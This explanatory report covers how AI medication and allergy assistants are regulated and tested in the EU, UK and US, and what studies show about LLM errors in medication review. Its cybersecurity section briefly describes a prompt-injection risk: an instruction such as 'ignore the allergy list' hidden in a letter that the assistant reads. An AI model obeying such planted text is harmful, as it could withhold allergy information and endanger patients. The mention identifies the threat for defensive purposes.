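The move rejected in May was part of the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*, a wider reform of device law published on 16 December 2025. The proposal would also amend Rule 11. RAPS reports that a Commission official told a conference the aim was to match software classes to clinical risk and avoid needlessly high ones. Solicitors Journal's *EU moves to reset medical devices regulation* argues that the amendment would change much less, because the new wording largely confirms that almost all device software belongs in class IIa or above.

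If the journal is right, the maker of the nurse's checker would still need a notified body. The proposal has no legal effect until Parliament and the Council agree on a text. Taylor Wessing expects the argument about how the AI Act should treat devices to continue in those negotiations. A company that plans to sell an assistant in the next year or two should follow the current Rule 11.

### Health data under the GDPR

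The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects a patient's medication list no matter who holds it. A home-care provider, its software vendor and a consumer chatbot company all have to comply, whereas HIPAA usually stops applying once the chatbot company receives the list.

Health data are a special category of data that organisations may process only if an exception applies. A care provider can rely on the exception for health care, which lets a nurse run a medication check without the patient's consent, but the people handling the data must be bound by professional secrecy. A chatbot company normally needs the patient's explicit consent, which it must be able to prove and which the patient can withdraw at any time.

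In October 2024 the Court of Justice ruled in a German case, *Lindenapotheke*, that what customers enter when they order medicines from an online pharmacy is health data, even if the medicines need no prescription. The operator of a supermarket app that records a customer's ibuprofen purchases could hardly argue that it holds only shopping data.

A vendor that processes records for a care provider may use them only on the provider's instructions. If the vendor trains its own product on them, it becomes responsible for that use and needs its own legal basis and an exception to the general ban on using health data. These rules still apply after names are removed if someone could still identify the patient. The care provider will usually have to assess the privacy risks before it starts using the AI system.

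The GDPR would make a European copy of Utah's pilot difficult. It restricts decisions that software makes alone and that significantly affect a person, and the restrictions are stricter when those decisions use health data. A company would need either the patient's explicit consent or a law that permits the practice in the public interest, and in both cases it would need safeguards such as a right to human review. It would also have to comply with national laws on who may prescribe. The UK has kept nearly the same data protection rules. It relaxed the limits on automated decisions in 2025, but not for decisions based on health data.

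### The European Health Data Space

The European Health Data Space, a regulation in force since March 2025, requires record systems to exchange data in a common European format. This is meant to give clinicians access to records from other hospitals, whether in the same city or another country, that they may not be able to see now.

| Date | What begins |
|---|---|
| 26 March 2027 | General application, although most of the practical duties start later |
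| 26 March 2029 | Exchange of patient summaries, electronic prescriptions and dispensing records; most rules on reusing data for research |
| 26 March 2031 | Exchange of laboratory results, medical images and discharge reports |

The patient summary covers allergies, current medicines and relevant past ones, which is most of what a medication assistant needs. Laboratory results come two years later, so the assistant might receive the patient's metformin prescription in the common format in 2029 but not her full kidney results until 2031. A common format also doesn't add missing information, so her allergy entry would still say "penicillin" without a reaction when it is shared across borders.

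Makers of EHR systems will have to include two standard components, one that exchanges data and one that logs who has viewed the data. They must test these components and put a CE mark on the system. The mark covers data exchange and logging, so it does not show that an interaction checker inside the system is safe. The Medical Device Coordination Group notes that a maker of a medical device or high-risk AI system who claims it works with these EHR systems must also meet the data exchange requirements.

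Patients will also gain the right to add information to their own records, marked as coming from them. The invented patient could enter her ibuprofen, and the nurse's assistant could read it. Her care provider could then learn about a medicine she had mentioned only to a chatbot that cannot pass the information on. This works only if the assistant searches patients' own entries and doesn't treat them as less important than prescriptions.

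Patients will also have a new right to hide parts of their records from health professionals, who will generally not see that anything is missing. This lets a patient keep a past addiction private, but it also means an assistant could wrongly report "no interactions found" with no sign of the error. "No interactions found in the records available" would be more accurate, and the nurse would still need to ask the patient.

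From 2029, the regulation will also let AI developers apply to a public body for a permit to train and test algorithms on health records. Developers will work in a secure computing environment, normally on records without names. Patients can opt out, and nobody may use the data for advertising.

### Who pays if the assistant is wrong?

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. It explicitly covers software, including AI that runs in the cloud. To claim compensation from the maker, an injured person must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered harm and that the defect caused it, but not that anyone was careless.

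Most patients could not prove a defect inside an LLM, so the directive helps them. If a patient has a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and if the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume that the product was defective or that the defect caused the harm when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the patient shows that her account is likely.

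Suppose the assistant's summary leaves out a patient's penicillin allergy and she goes into anaphylactic shock after a dose of amoxicillin. Her lawyer could ask for the logs, the test results and any earlier reports of missed allergies. If a later update caused the fault, the maker could not avoid liability by showing that the software worked on the day of sale, because the maker still controls the updates. If the maker is outside the EU, the patient can generally sue the importer or the maker's authorised representative.

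A company cannot exclude this liability in its terms of service, so Doctronic's former cap on damages would not limit such a claim. National law, not the directive, determines whether the nurse or doctor was also at fault. Unlike a regulation, the directive does not apply directly. Each member state had until 9 December to write it into its own law, and patients in a country that is late may have to wait.

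Britain has its own product liability act, passed in 1987 and written with physical goods in mind. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, began reviewing the act in 2025, partly because it is unclear how far it covers software.

### Great Britain's device rules

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates devices in the UK. Northern Ireland follows the EU's MDR, but England, Scotland and Wales use 2002 regulations based on the old EU directive interpreted in *Snitem*. The definition of a device is therefore very similar in Great Britain and the EU, but the device classes differ.

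MHRA's *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026) sets out the two classification rules that matter most for this kind of software. Software that allows "direct diagnosis" is generally class IIa and needs approval from an outside body. Most other software is class I, so its maker registers it with the MHRA and declares that it complies. A warning that ibuprofen interacts with apixaban is not a diagnosis. On the most natural reading, software that gives this warning is class I in Great Britain and at least class IIa in the EU. The class of insulin software is less certain, because software that influences the use of another device takes that device's class.

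The MHRA published this guidance on 29 July 2026 for tools that listen to consultations and write notes, but its examples apply equally to a medication assistant. Software that drafts a discharge letter from the patient's record for a clinician to edit is not a medical device. Software that turns a conversation into entries for a medication list is not a device either, even if it points out missing data. An assistant could therefore remind the nurse that the penicillin entry lists no reaction and still not be a device, but it becomes one if it goes on to suggest a treatment.

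Marketing can also affect whether a tool counts as a device. In one example, a tool that only summarises conversations becomes a device because its maker claims that it "guides diagnosis and treatment planning". In another, the MHRA treats a product with a button for "generated insights" as a device, even though its maker says that the product gives no clinical advice.

The Royal College of Physicians fears that similar tools will face different rules depending on how companies describe them, and that responsibility will fall on individual clinicians and hospitals. The two examples show that a maker can't avoid regulation by wording alone, which answers part of the first concern. The second is hard to dismiss, because a summary that omits an allergy is dangerous even if its maker promised only a summary, and the MHRA's approach leaves the NHS to catch the mistake.

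The NHS had been more cautious. In October 2025 it required suppliers on its register of note-writing tools to hold class I device status, according to the AI and Digital Regulations Service's *Latest news*. In *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products*, which followed the MHRA guidance, NHS England tells NHS organisations to check a product's certification if it needs any, and reminds them that they are responsible for using the product safely.

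### Two safety standards and a hazard log

In England, two NHS standards apply to health software whether or not it is a medical device. DCB0129 covers the software's maker, and DCB0160 covers the organisation that deploys it, such as an NHS trust. Both the maker and the organisation must appoint a clinical safety officer (a registered clinician trained in risk management), keep a hazard log, and write a safety case explaining why the remaining risks are acceptable.

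A hazard log lists the ways the software could contribute to harm. The invented entry below uses a scale from NHS guidance that combines severity and likelihood into a score from 1 (lowest risk) to 5.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The summary omits a penicillin allergy that is in the patient's records |
| Possible causes | The allergy appears only in a scanned letter; the LLM leaves it out; the family doctor's allergy list fails to load |
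| Possible harm | A prescriber relies on the summary and orders amoxicillin; anaphylaxis, possibly death |
| Initial risk | Severity major, likelihood medium: score 3 |
| Maker's controls | Copy the allergy list into every summary by fixed rule, without the LLM; show which sources loaded; never display "no allergies" when the list is merely empty |
| Trust's controls | Nurses ask about allergies before requesting an antibiotic; the prescribing system's own allergy check stays switched on |
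| Remaining risk | Severity major, likelihood very low: score 2 |
| Evidence | Tests on records whose allergies appear only in free text; a monthly check of real summaries |
| Status | Open until both safety officers have accepted the evidence |

The controls do not make anaphylaxis less severe, so they can lower the risk score only by making the mistake less likely. The claim that the likelihood is now "very low" needs supporting test results, and a safety officer who accepts it without them has completed the form without checking that the risk fell.

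The trust should adapt the maker's log to its own conditions rather than just copy it. If its nurses work in villages with poor phone reception, the allergy list may fail to load more often than the maker assumed. The trust's log also needs a separate entry for the opposite mistake, presenting an old penicillin label as a proven allergy.

NHS buyers also use the Digital Technology Assessment Criteria, a questionnaire about clinical safety, data protection, cybersecurity, compatibility with other systems, and usability. The maker's DCB0129 documents cover much of the clinical safety part. For a small company, the questionnaire may matter as much as device law, because a trust can refuse to buy a product that fails it. The AI and Digital Regulations Service's *All developers' guidance* collects the official advice, starting with how to tell whether a product is a device.

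These safeguards apply only when an organisation deploys the software. If a patient downloads a medication app herself, no NHS trust has written a DCB0160 safety case for it.

### What the national commission recommended

The MHRA set up an independent commission in September 2025 to advise on new rules. The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare (2026) published its recommendations on 10 September, and the government has promised a response. The recommendations do not change the law unless the government acts on them.

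The most important recommendation for medication assistants concerns class I devices. According to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*, makers of many AI products put them in this class themselves, so regulators know little about their risks and benefits. The commission thinks some of these products may need more scrutiny before use, and it wants a clearer definition of a device and a new classification system. If the government agrees, a drug-interaction checker is an obvious candidate for a higher class.

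The commission also proposes staged authorisation, in which a new model would begin under close supervision and gain wider permission as evidence builds up. MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) compares this to a learner driver's L-plates. Utah's renewal pilot also works in stages, but its plan came from an agreement with a single company, whereas the commission wants the device regulator to run a regular route to authorisation. The commission's other proposals include continuous monitoring of products in use, a public database of safety problems, and fines for makers who break the rules.

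Contracts between makers and care providers would also have to set out who controls which risks, so that frontline staff do not carry the whole burden. This would partly address the RCP's complaint, but only if the provider has people who can do what the contract requires. Jennifer Dixon, head of the Health Foundation, a charity that did research for the commission, said "the real test" would be whether the NHS had the capacity and skills to monitor AI at scale.

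The model is better suited to an assistant that a trust gives its nurses than to an app that the patient buys. The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare did discuss AI sold directly to consumers, according to the *Summary minutes* of its December 2025 meeting.

### The nurse's warning and the patient's warning

In every case, the message is that taking ibuprofen with apixaban increases the risk of bleeding. The table shows how device law would probably treat this message, depending on whether the maker intended it for the nurse or the patient.

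| | Warning for the nurse | Warning for the patient |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Not a device, if she can review the basis for it | Device, probably under enforcement discretion |
| European Union | Device, class IIa or higher; notified body | Device, class IIa or higher; notified body; extra requirements for lay users |
| Great Britain | Device, probably class I; maker's own declaration; NHS standards in England | Device, probably class I; NHS standards in England only if a care provider supplies it |

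Who reads the warning determines its legal status only in the United States, but in Europe it still affects the design. The MDR requires a device for lay users to suit their skills and circumstances, so the maker would have to show that a 78-year-old understands the message and does not stop taking her apixaban because of it.

The EU has the strictest rules for both nurses' and patients' software, and the rules differ most for nurses' software. A nurse's checker may need no device authorisation in the United States, while a French competitor spends months being assessed by a notified body. For software that warns patients, US companies can often release a product without FDA review, and British companies can often do so without review by an outside body. Patients in both countries, who are least able to spot a mistake, may therefore be using software that no regulator has examined.

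If a company starts in the United States and its checker was never regulated as a device there, it will have little paperwork it can reuse in Europe. It would have to build a quality system and a clinical evaluation from scratch, which is easier if it has kept its test results and a record of every change to the model. A company that starts in the EU will already have most of what a British trust asks for, but it still needs a hazard log and a clinical safety officer.

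## How well does AI handle medication and allergy information in tests?

In tests, AI is good at noticing that something is wrong with a patient's medicines, but less reliable at identifying the problem and deciding what to do. *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (Normand, Borsi and colleagues, 2025), the study closest to real practice, tested an LLM on the records of 277 patients. The LLM flagged every patient who needed a change, but its answer was fully correct for only 47% of all 277 patients. Pharmacists have found more medication problems when they used AI than when they didn't. None of the studies below tested an assistant in patients' homes, and only one counted allergy conflicts separately.

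### Four kinds of error

An assistant could fail the invented patient in four ways:

- **Misreading the record:** its summary leaves out her apixaban.
- **Missing a conflict:** it lists both apixaban and ibuprofen but gives no warning.
- **Raising a false alarm:** it warns the nurse about two medicines that are safe together.
- **Giving wrong advice about a real conflict:** it notices the ibuprofen and tells her to stop the apixaban.

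A single score can hide these differences. An assistant that flagged every patient would catch everyone with a problem, but it would be useless because its flags wouldn't distinguish them from other patients.

### How well do alerts and clinicians do without AI?

Clinicians override most conventional allergy alerts. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (Masud, Cimino and Colicchio, 2026) examined the 101,492 drug-allergy alerts that prescribers received at an Alabama hospital in 2023. Prescribers overrode 98.9% of all the alerts and 98.5% of those where the recorded reaction was potentially life-threatening. An earlier review found override rates of 44% to 97%.

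Many of these overrides were probably reasonable. Only 9.7% of the alerts were for the exact drug on the patient's allergy list, and the rest were for related drugs. In 70% of cases the patient had received the prescribed drug before, often after someone had recorded the allergy. But prescribers may also have dismissed alerts out of habit, which could lead them to dismiss a dangerous one.

Clinicians also miss problems when they check prescriptions themselves. In *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review* (Liu, Ding and colleagues, 2026), two junior pharmacists checked 213 real prescriptions from a Shanghai hospital. Without AI, they missed 28 of the 62 that contained a problem (45%). In *Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety* (Ong, Jin and colleagues, 2025), six pharmacists in Singapore reviewed 40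 complex written cases containing 91 errors. Working alone, they identified 46% of the errors on average.

Most of these pharmacists were early in their careers, so experienced ones might do better. Neither study included home-care nurses.

### Can AI read the medication list?

LLMs seem more likely to leave a medicine out of a list than to invent one. *Serialisation Strategy Matters* (2026) tested how well models could turn records in the FHIR data format into a medication list. Omissions outnumbered inventions for every combination of model and data layout. The study cites a large evaluation of AI-written clinical notes with a similar pattern, in which 3.45% of the content was missing and 1.47% was invented.

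Omissions are also harder to catch. A nurse may notice an unfamiliar drug in a summary, but she has to open the original record to see that apixaban is missing.

Reported accuracy is often high. Elkhalifa, Devey and colleagues (2026), in *Computational Approaches to Penicillin Allergy De-labelling*, cite evaluations in which LLMs identified at least 90% of the clinical findings in notes and extracted data from synthetic records with more than 98% accuracy. Real records are usually messier than synthetic ones. Even a 2% error rate per medicine would produce a mistake in nearly one in five lists of ten medicines.

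Deciding what counts as an error can also be hard. *Characterizing Treatment-Context Medication Evidence Across Clinic Notes and Structured EHR Medication History* (2026) points out that clinic notes often record when a patient starts, stops or pauses a medicine, while the EHR's medication list may not. If testers treat that list as the right answer, they could mark an assistant wrong for reading the notes correctly.

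Larger tests may soon be easier to run because *MIMIC-Note-Extract* (2026) provides medication lists from the discharge summaries of about 300,000 hospital admissions, and allergy details for nearly 170,000.

### Does AI notice a recorded allergy?

*RxEval* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), the one study that counted allergy conflicts separately, found that models sometimes prescribe a drug on the patient's allergy list. It tested 16 LLMs on 1,547 multiple-choice questions built from the records of 584 American hospital patients. Each question described a patient's history, allergies, medicines and test results, and the model had to choose which of several medicines to prescribe. The correct answers were the medicines the hospital's doctors had ordered.

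The researchers designed the wrong answers to be tempting. They used an LLM to explain why a doctor had chosen a drug, then removed or changed one fact in the explanation. For a patient with pneumonia and a penicillin allergy, for example, ignoring the allergy makes amoxicillin-clavulanate look like a standard choice. A physician who reviewed 95 wrong answers considered 97% of them clearly inappropriate.

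No model chose exactly the right medicines in more than half of the questions. GPT-5 did best on this measure, with 48.7%.

Two smaller models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3 Flash, together chose a drug from the patient's allergy list in 137 cases. When the researchers repeated the allergy list at the end of the question, 117 of those errors (85%) disappeared. The models therefore seem to have missed the allergy in a long record rather than lacked the knowledge to avoid the drug. GPT-5.4, a stronger model, also made this kind of mistake when it chose enoxaparin for a patient with a recorded allergy to heparin, a closely related drug.

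The 137 cases do not give a miss rate, because that also depends on how many questions offered a drug the patient was allergic to. But they are a good reason to use a rule-based allergy checker alongside an LLM.

*RxEval* also treats every allergy entry as true. A model scores well for avoiding penicillin in a patient like the invented one, even though her allergy label may be wrong. Elkhalifa and colleagues warn that a system trained on such records could be safe but of little practical use. They describe a prototype, HELIOT, which also considers what the reaction was and whether the patient has since tolerated the drug. HELIOT outperformed conventional alerts, but only on synthetic patients.

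### What happened with real NHS records?

Normand and colleagues chose their 277 patients from a database of more than two million adults in Cheshire and Merseyside. They deliberately included many complicated cases, so 206 patients had a problem that needed action. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b reviewed each patient's coded record, which contained no free-text notes. An experienced clinician judged the problems the model identified and the changes it proposed.

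| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| Did the model flag the patients who had a problem? | 206 of 206 |
| Did it avoid flagging patients who had none? | 59 of 71 |
| Among patients with a problem, did it identify all the problems correctly? | 121 of 206 |
| If so, did it recommend the right action? | 71 of 121 |

The model gave fully correct advice for 71 patients and correctly left another 59 alone, for a total of 130 of 277, or 47%. When it did not identify all the problems correctly, it always found at least one real problem but missed others or added false ones.

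Only 14% of the failures were factual errors, such as the claim that a brand of heart medicine contained an opioid. Most failures came from misapplying correct medical knowledge. For example, the model recommended restarting four heart medicines for a frail 80-year-old woman who had stopped them nine months earlier. It also treated two strengths of ramipril as an accidental duplicate, when the patient needed both tablets to make up the intended dose.

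One case, like the invented patient's, involved an NSAID. The model recognised that the NSAID interacted with methotrexate, but recommended withholding the methotrexate. That could have caused a serious condition to return, and the clinician thought the model should have suggested asking a specialist. An assistant would make the same kind of mistake if it told the invented patient to stop her apixaban because of the ibuprofen.

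A clinician estimated that about 92% of the errors would cause no harm or only mild harm if someone followed the advice without checking it, and 7.5% would cause moderate harm. One error, a recommendation to stop a heart medicine immediately, could have caused severe harm.

The results also varied from run to run. When the model again reviewed patients it had originally cleared, it flagged them about 37% of the time. A nurse could therefore get a warning about a patient that she had not received the day before, even though the record had not changed.

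### What do simulated cases add?

Simulated cases let researchers test many more situations, but the scores depend heavily on how the researchers design the questions. In *RxSafeBench*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2025) created 2,443 simulated conversations between doctors and patients. After each conversation, a model chose among a safe drug, an unrelated drug and one that would treat the complaint but was dangerous for that patient.

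The best model, DeepSeek-R1, was right in 59% of cases where a patient's condition made a drug unsafe, and in 38% of cases involving a drug interaction. GPT-4 scored 43% on the first type and 30% on the second. Random guessing would score about 33%. GPT-4 did slightly worse than that on interactions, presumably because the dangerous drug looked like the obvious treatment.

These results are weak evidence about real patients. LLMs generated the conversations, and GPT-4 rated their realism. The researchers considered a drug safe if their database did not list the scenario's risk for that drug, although the drug might have been unsuitable for another reason.

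Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, tested medical advice more broadly, using 100 cases based on questions that doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford. A panel of doctors rated the benefit or harm of 4,249 possible actions. Following the advice of the 20 LLMs and four specialised clinical tools tested could cause severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system, compared with 37% for doing nothing.

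More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as failing to recommend an important test. The scoring was strict, because a model could lose marks for an action it left implicit. Still, the high share of omissions suggests that testers should look for missing advice as carefully as for bad advice. The clinical tools, which search medical sources before answering, made fewer severe errors than the general-purpose models.

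### Does a clinician with AI do better than either alone?

In the Shanghai study, pharmacists did best when working with AI. Liu and colleagues gave them alerts from Qwen3-14B, a fairly small model running on the hospital's own computers. Before each check, the software gave the model the relevant text from the drugs' official leaflets.

| Who checked the prescriptions | Problem prescriptions found | Good prescriptions wrongly flagged |
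|---|---|---|
| Pharmacist alone | 34 of 62 | 9 of 151 |
| AI alone | 62 of 62 | 15 of 151 |
| Pharmacist with AI | 61 of 62 | 5 of 151 |

The average check also took about half as long with AI. But most of the problems were drugs that did not match the diagnosis, and none was a significant drug interaction. The software had no access to the patients' allergies, kidney test results or previous medicines. The study supports using AI to check prescriptions against leaflets, but it does not show whether AI would detect an interaction such as ibuprofen with apixaban.

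Without the leaflet text, the model made false statements about 42 of the 213 prescriptions, including 16 invented interactions. With it, the number fell to 10, but eight of those were errors about interactions.

False alarms would also make up a larger share of alerts where problems are less common. In this sample, 29% of prescriptions had a problem, and about 80% of the AI's alerts were right. If only 50 of every 1,000 prescriptions had a problem, an AI with the same accuracy would flag all 50 but also about 94 good prescriptions, so only about 35% of its alerts would be right. Nurses might then start ignoring the alerts, as prescribers do with conventional ones.

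Ong and colleagues also found the best results when pharmacists worked with AI. Pharmacists using Claude 3.5 Sonnet identified 61% of the errors, compared with 46% for pharmacists alone and 51% for the model alone. The differences were not statistically significant, so this is weaker evidence than the Shanghai result.

Doctors benefited less in a randomised study by Wu and colleagues, in which 101 American doctors wrote treatment plans, some with GPT-5.4 and some without AI. The doctors did better with the model but still scored lower than many AI systems working alone, largely because they left out good suggestions it had made. If they had included everything it suggested, they would have scored higher than both they and the model did.

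The difference may be due to the task. The pharmacists in Shanghai had to accept or reject specific alerts, while the doctors had to write a complete plan and decide what to include from a conversation. A home-care assistant that gives the nurse a short list of possible conflicts would be closer to the Shanghai system.

Better treatment plans may not improve patients' health. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 9,691 patients at 16 Kenyan clinics. Clinicians with AI wrote better notes and treatment plans, but treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of their patients, compared with 2.0% of patients whose clinicians had no AI. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the estimate favoured AI but was still compatible with no benefit. The trial covered all kinds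 of primary care, not just medicines, and only 1.5% of the patients were over 55.

### Do clinicians accept wrong advice?

Clinicians sometimes accept bad advice from AI and reject a lot of good advice. In Shanghai, the pharmacists accepted five of the AI's 15 false alarms and dismissed one genuine warning. In Singapore, pharmacists who used AI became less accurate at identifying dosing errors, which are a serious concern for patients who inject insulin. They identified 52% of these errors alone but only 43% with the model.

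In the Kenyan trial, by contrast, clinicians often did not fully follow AI advice that experts considered sound. Experts reviewed 1,000 of the AI's most serious alerts and rated 92% of the advice as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed it fully in 19.5% of cases and ignored it completely in 23%. The experts thought the clinicians' response was justified in 28% of cases.

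Clinicians who evaluate an AI system may be influenced by its answers. In the NHS study, the clinician saw the model's answer before judging each patient, and the two agreed on whether the patient had any problem in 95.7% of cases. Based on how often the model changed its own answer, Normand and colleagues calculated that agreement should have been no higher than about 88% if the clinician had judged independently. The model's perfect score for flagging patients with a problem is therefore probably too high. Utah's agreement rates for prescription renewals have a similar weakness, as explained earlier.

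### What happens when patients use a chatbot?

A chatbot can do well when tested alone and still fail to help the person using it. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 British adults descriptions of medical situations and asked them what might be wrong and what kind of care to seek. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group used whatever they would normally use at home, such as a search engine.

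The models identified a relevant condition in 95% of cases when the researchers gave them the full descriptions directly. People using the same models did so in fewer than 35% of cases, which was worse than the control group, and they were no better than the control group at choosing the right kind of care.

Part of the trouble was that users left out important details. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers examined closely, the first message contained only some of the necessary information. Users also failed to act on correct suggestions. The chatbot also gave conflicting advice to two people who described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, telling one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

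The same thing could easily happen with medicines, although the scenarios were not about managing them. The invented patient might ask, "Is it safe to take something for my knee?" without mentioning her apixaban. The voice app in the Stanford insulin trial reduced this risk by asking for the same few facts every day.

In *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025), doctors rated 888 answers that four chatbots gave to patients' questions. The share they considered unsafe ranged from 5% for Claude to 13% for GPT-4o and Llama 3. The study did not test whether patients would have followed the advice.

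More recent evidence is more encouraging but concerns an easier task. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) offered 5,960 American adults one of three AI tools to help them prepare for a medical appointment. People who used either of the two specially designed tools were more likely to feel prepared than those who used an ordinary chatbot, and clinicians gave all three similarly high safety ratings. However, the study had no comparison group without AI, and feeling prepared for an appointment doesn't mean that a person will decide correctly whether to take a tablet.

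### Have researchers tested the latest models?

Most of these scores come from models that are no longer the best available.

| Study | Models | Errors measured |
|---|---|---|
| Normand and colleagues | gpt-oss-120b, with smaller comparisons | Missed problems, false alarms, wrong advice |
| Chen and colleagues | 16 models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | Missed allergies, wrong choice of medicine |
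| Zhao and colleagues | Eight models, including GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1 | Missed interactions and other conflicts |
| Wu and colleagues | 20 LLMs and four clinical tools; doctors used GPT-5.4 | Missing or harmful advice |
| Liu and colleagues | Qwen3-14B | Missed problems, false alarms, invented facts |
| Ong and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Missed problems, false alarms |
| *Serialisation Strategy Matters* | Several, including BioMistral | Misread medication lists |
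| Bean and colleagues | GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ | Users' wrong conclusions and choices |

GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro are the newest models in the medication tests, and companies have since released stronger ones. The low scores in *RxSafeBench* and the results of the trial with lay users are therefore weak evidence of what current models can do.

Newer models usually do better, but not always. Chen and colleagues scored models out of 100, rewarding the right choices of medicine and penalising wrong ones. GPT-4o scored 58.9 and GPT-5 scored 71.8, but GPT-5.4 scored only 71.9. A care provider should therefore test the exact version it plans to use, instead of assuming that an update has fixed an earlier fault.

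### Why a high score doesn't prove safety at home

Most tests give the model the facts it needs, but the record of a patient at home may not contain them. Suppose an assistant catches 98% of dangerous interactions when both drugs are on the patient's list. If only half of the apixaban patients who take ibuprofen have ibuprofen on their list, the assistant will flag the interaction for 49% of them. A better model could raise the 98%, but it would still miss unrecorded ibuprofen unless it asked patients whether they take it.

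Many of these tests don't measure whether a model asks for missing information. *RxEval* told models to reply only with the letters of their chosen answers. The NHS system had to make its recommendations from the record alone, and its most common failure was acting before getting more information, which happened with 42 patients. Neither test shows whether a model would ask the invented patient about her penicillin reaction.

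Researchers may also exclude the most difficult records. Normand and colleagues selected 300 patients but left out 23 because their data were poor or insufficient. This made the remaining cases easier to judge, but home-care nurses must also care for patients with incomplete records. The model did worse with patients on many medicines, averaging 0.65 out of 1 for those taking 15 or more, compared with 0.83 for those taking four or fewer.

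Even the perfect score for flagging patients with a problem depended on what was in the record, because the clinician who checked the model's answers saw the same information as the model. If both missed an unrecorded danger, the study would have counted the model's answer as correct.

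## What validation does a system need before clinical use?

Validation means gathering evidence that a product does its intended job safely for the people who will use it. The maker of an FDA-regulated device must manage the device's risks, control software development, test the device with users, secure it and support the claims made for it. The FDA requires none of this for functions that fall outside US device law, which can include a well-designed allergy warning for a nurse. A home-care agency that buys software with such a function has to ask for the evidence itself. In August 2026 the FDA published ideas for testing generative AI devices, but they are not requirements.

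### What makers must do now

Since February 2026, the FDA's Quality Management System Regulation has required device makers to follow ISO 13485, an international standard for quality systems that calls for risk management throughout a product's development. More specific standards are formally voluntary in the United States, but the FDA recognises them, so most makers use them rather than justify their own methods.

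| Area | Main standard or rule | Question for an allergy checker |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | ISO 14971 | How could a missed allergy reach the patient, and what would stop it? |
| Software life cycle | IEC 62304 | Can the maker trace each requirement to a test that the software passed? |
| Human factors | IEC 62366-1 and FDA guidance | Do nurses notice the warning and understand it? |
| Cybersecurity | Section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act | Could an attacker delete or change an allergy entry? |
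| Performance | The FDA's review before sale | Does the evidence support what the maker claims? |

ISO 14971 defines risk as the combination of the likelihood and severity of a harm. The manufacturer lists the ways its product could contribute to harm, estimates each risk, reduces it and checks that the remedy works. Under the standard, a safer design takes priority over a protective measure such as an alarm, and both take priority over a written warning. A fixed rule that copies the whole allergy list onto the nurse's screen is therefore better than an instruction in the manual to look for omissions.

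IEC 62304 covers the planning, design, testing and maintenance of software. As amended in 2015, it puts software that could contribute to death or serious injury in the most demanding of its three classes. An LLM bought from another company would normally count as "software of unknown provenance", because the system's maker did not develop it under the standard. The maker must specify what it needs from the LLM and review the LLM's known faults. This is harder for an LLM than for a database, because nobody can list in advance all the sentences an LLM will misread.

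The FDA's 2016 human factors guidance recommends a final test with at least 15 people from each group of users. An app for both nurses and patients would therefore need at least 30 people. A problem that affects one user in ten has about a 79% chance of appearing at least once in a group of 15.

Section 524B applies to devices that can connect to the internet. It requires the maker to give the FDA a plan for finding and fixing security weaknesses, and a list of the software components. An assistant that reads letters has an extra weakness, because someone could hide an instruction to the LLM, such as "ignore the allergy list", in a letter.

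The performance evidence a system needs depends on what its maker claims it does. If the maker claims only that the system displays recorded allergies, it must show that the display is complete and accurate, while a claim that the system prevents allergic reactions would need evidence from patients. There is no general pass mark. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* reports that the FDA has authorised about 1,450 AI devices, most of them through the 510(k) route. The report found no generative AI device among them, perhaps because the FDA's summary of UpDoc does not mention an LLM.

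### What the FDA is considering for generative AI

The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* is a discussion paper from 18 August 2026. The FDA states that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance, changes no policy and sets no expectations for the evidence in future applications. The agency also leaves open whether it has the legal power to do what the paper discusses.

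A government spokesperson told the trade news site MedTech Dive that the responses would inform future guidance. That guidance could take months or years, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The FDA published a discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, but the main guidance came years later.

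The FDA suggests placing each software function on a grid, with one axis for how independently the function acts and the other for how serious the consequences could be if someone relied on a wrong output. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) describes four positions on the independence axis. The medication examples in this table are illustrations and don't come from the FDA.

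| What the function does | Medication example |
|---|---|
| Informs without directing action | Lists the patient's recorded allergies |
| Gives information that directs action | Tells her not to take the amoxicillin |
| Acts under a professional's supervision | Prepares a renewal for a doctor to approve |
| Acts on its own | Renews her apixaban without a doctor's approval |

The second axis runs from limited to severe consequences. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) reports that the FDA places advice to use hydrocortisone for poison ivy low on the grid. The FDA places advice on adjusting basal insulin high, even though the software only provides information and the patient injects the insulin herself.

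A system's risk does not depend only on how independently it acts. The FDA considers software that prescribes antibiotics on its own for confirmed strep throat less risky than software that starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke. But penicillins are a standard treatment for strep throat, so the antibiotic software would be more dangerous for a patient whose record omits a real penicillin allergy.

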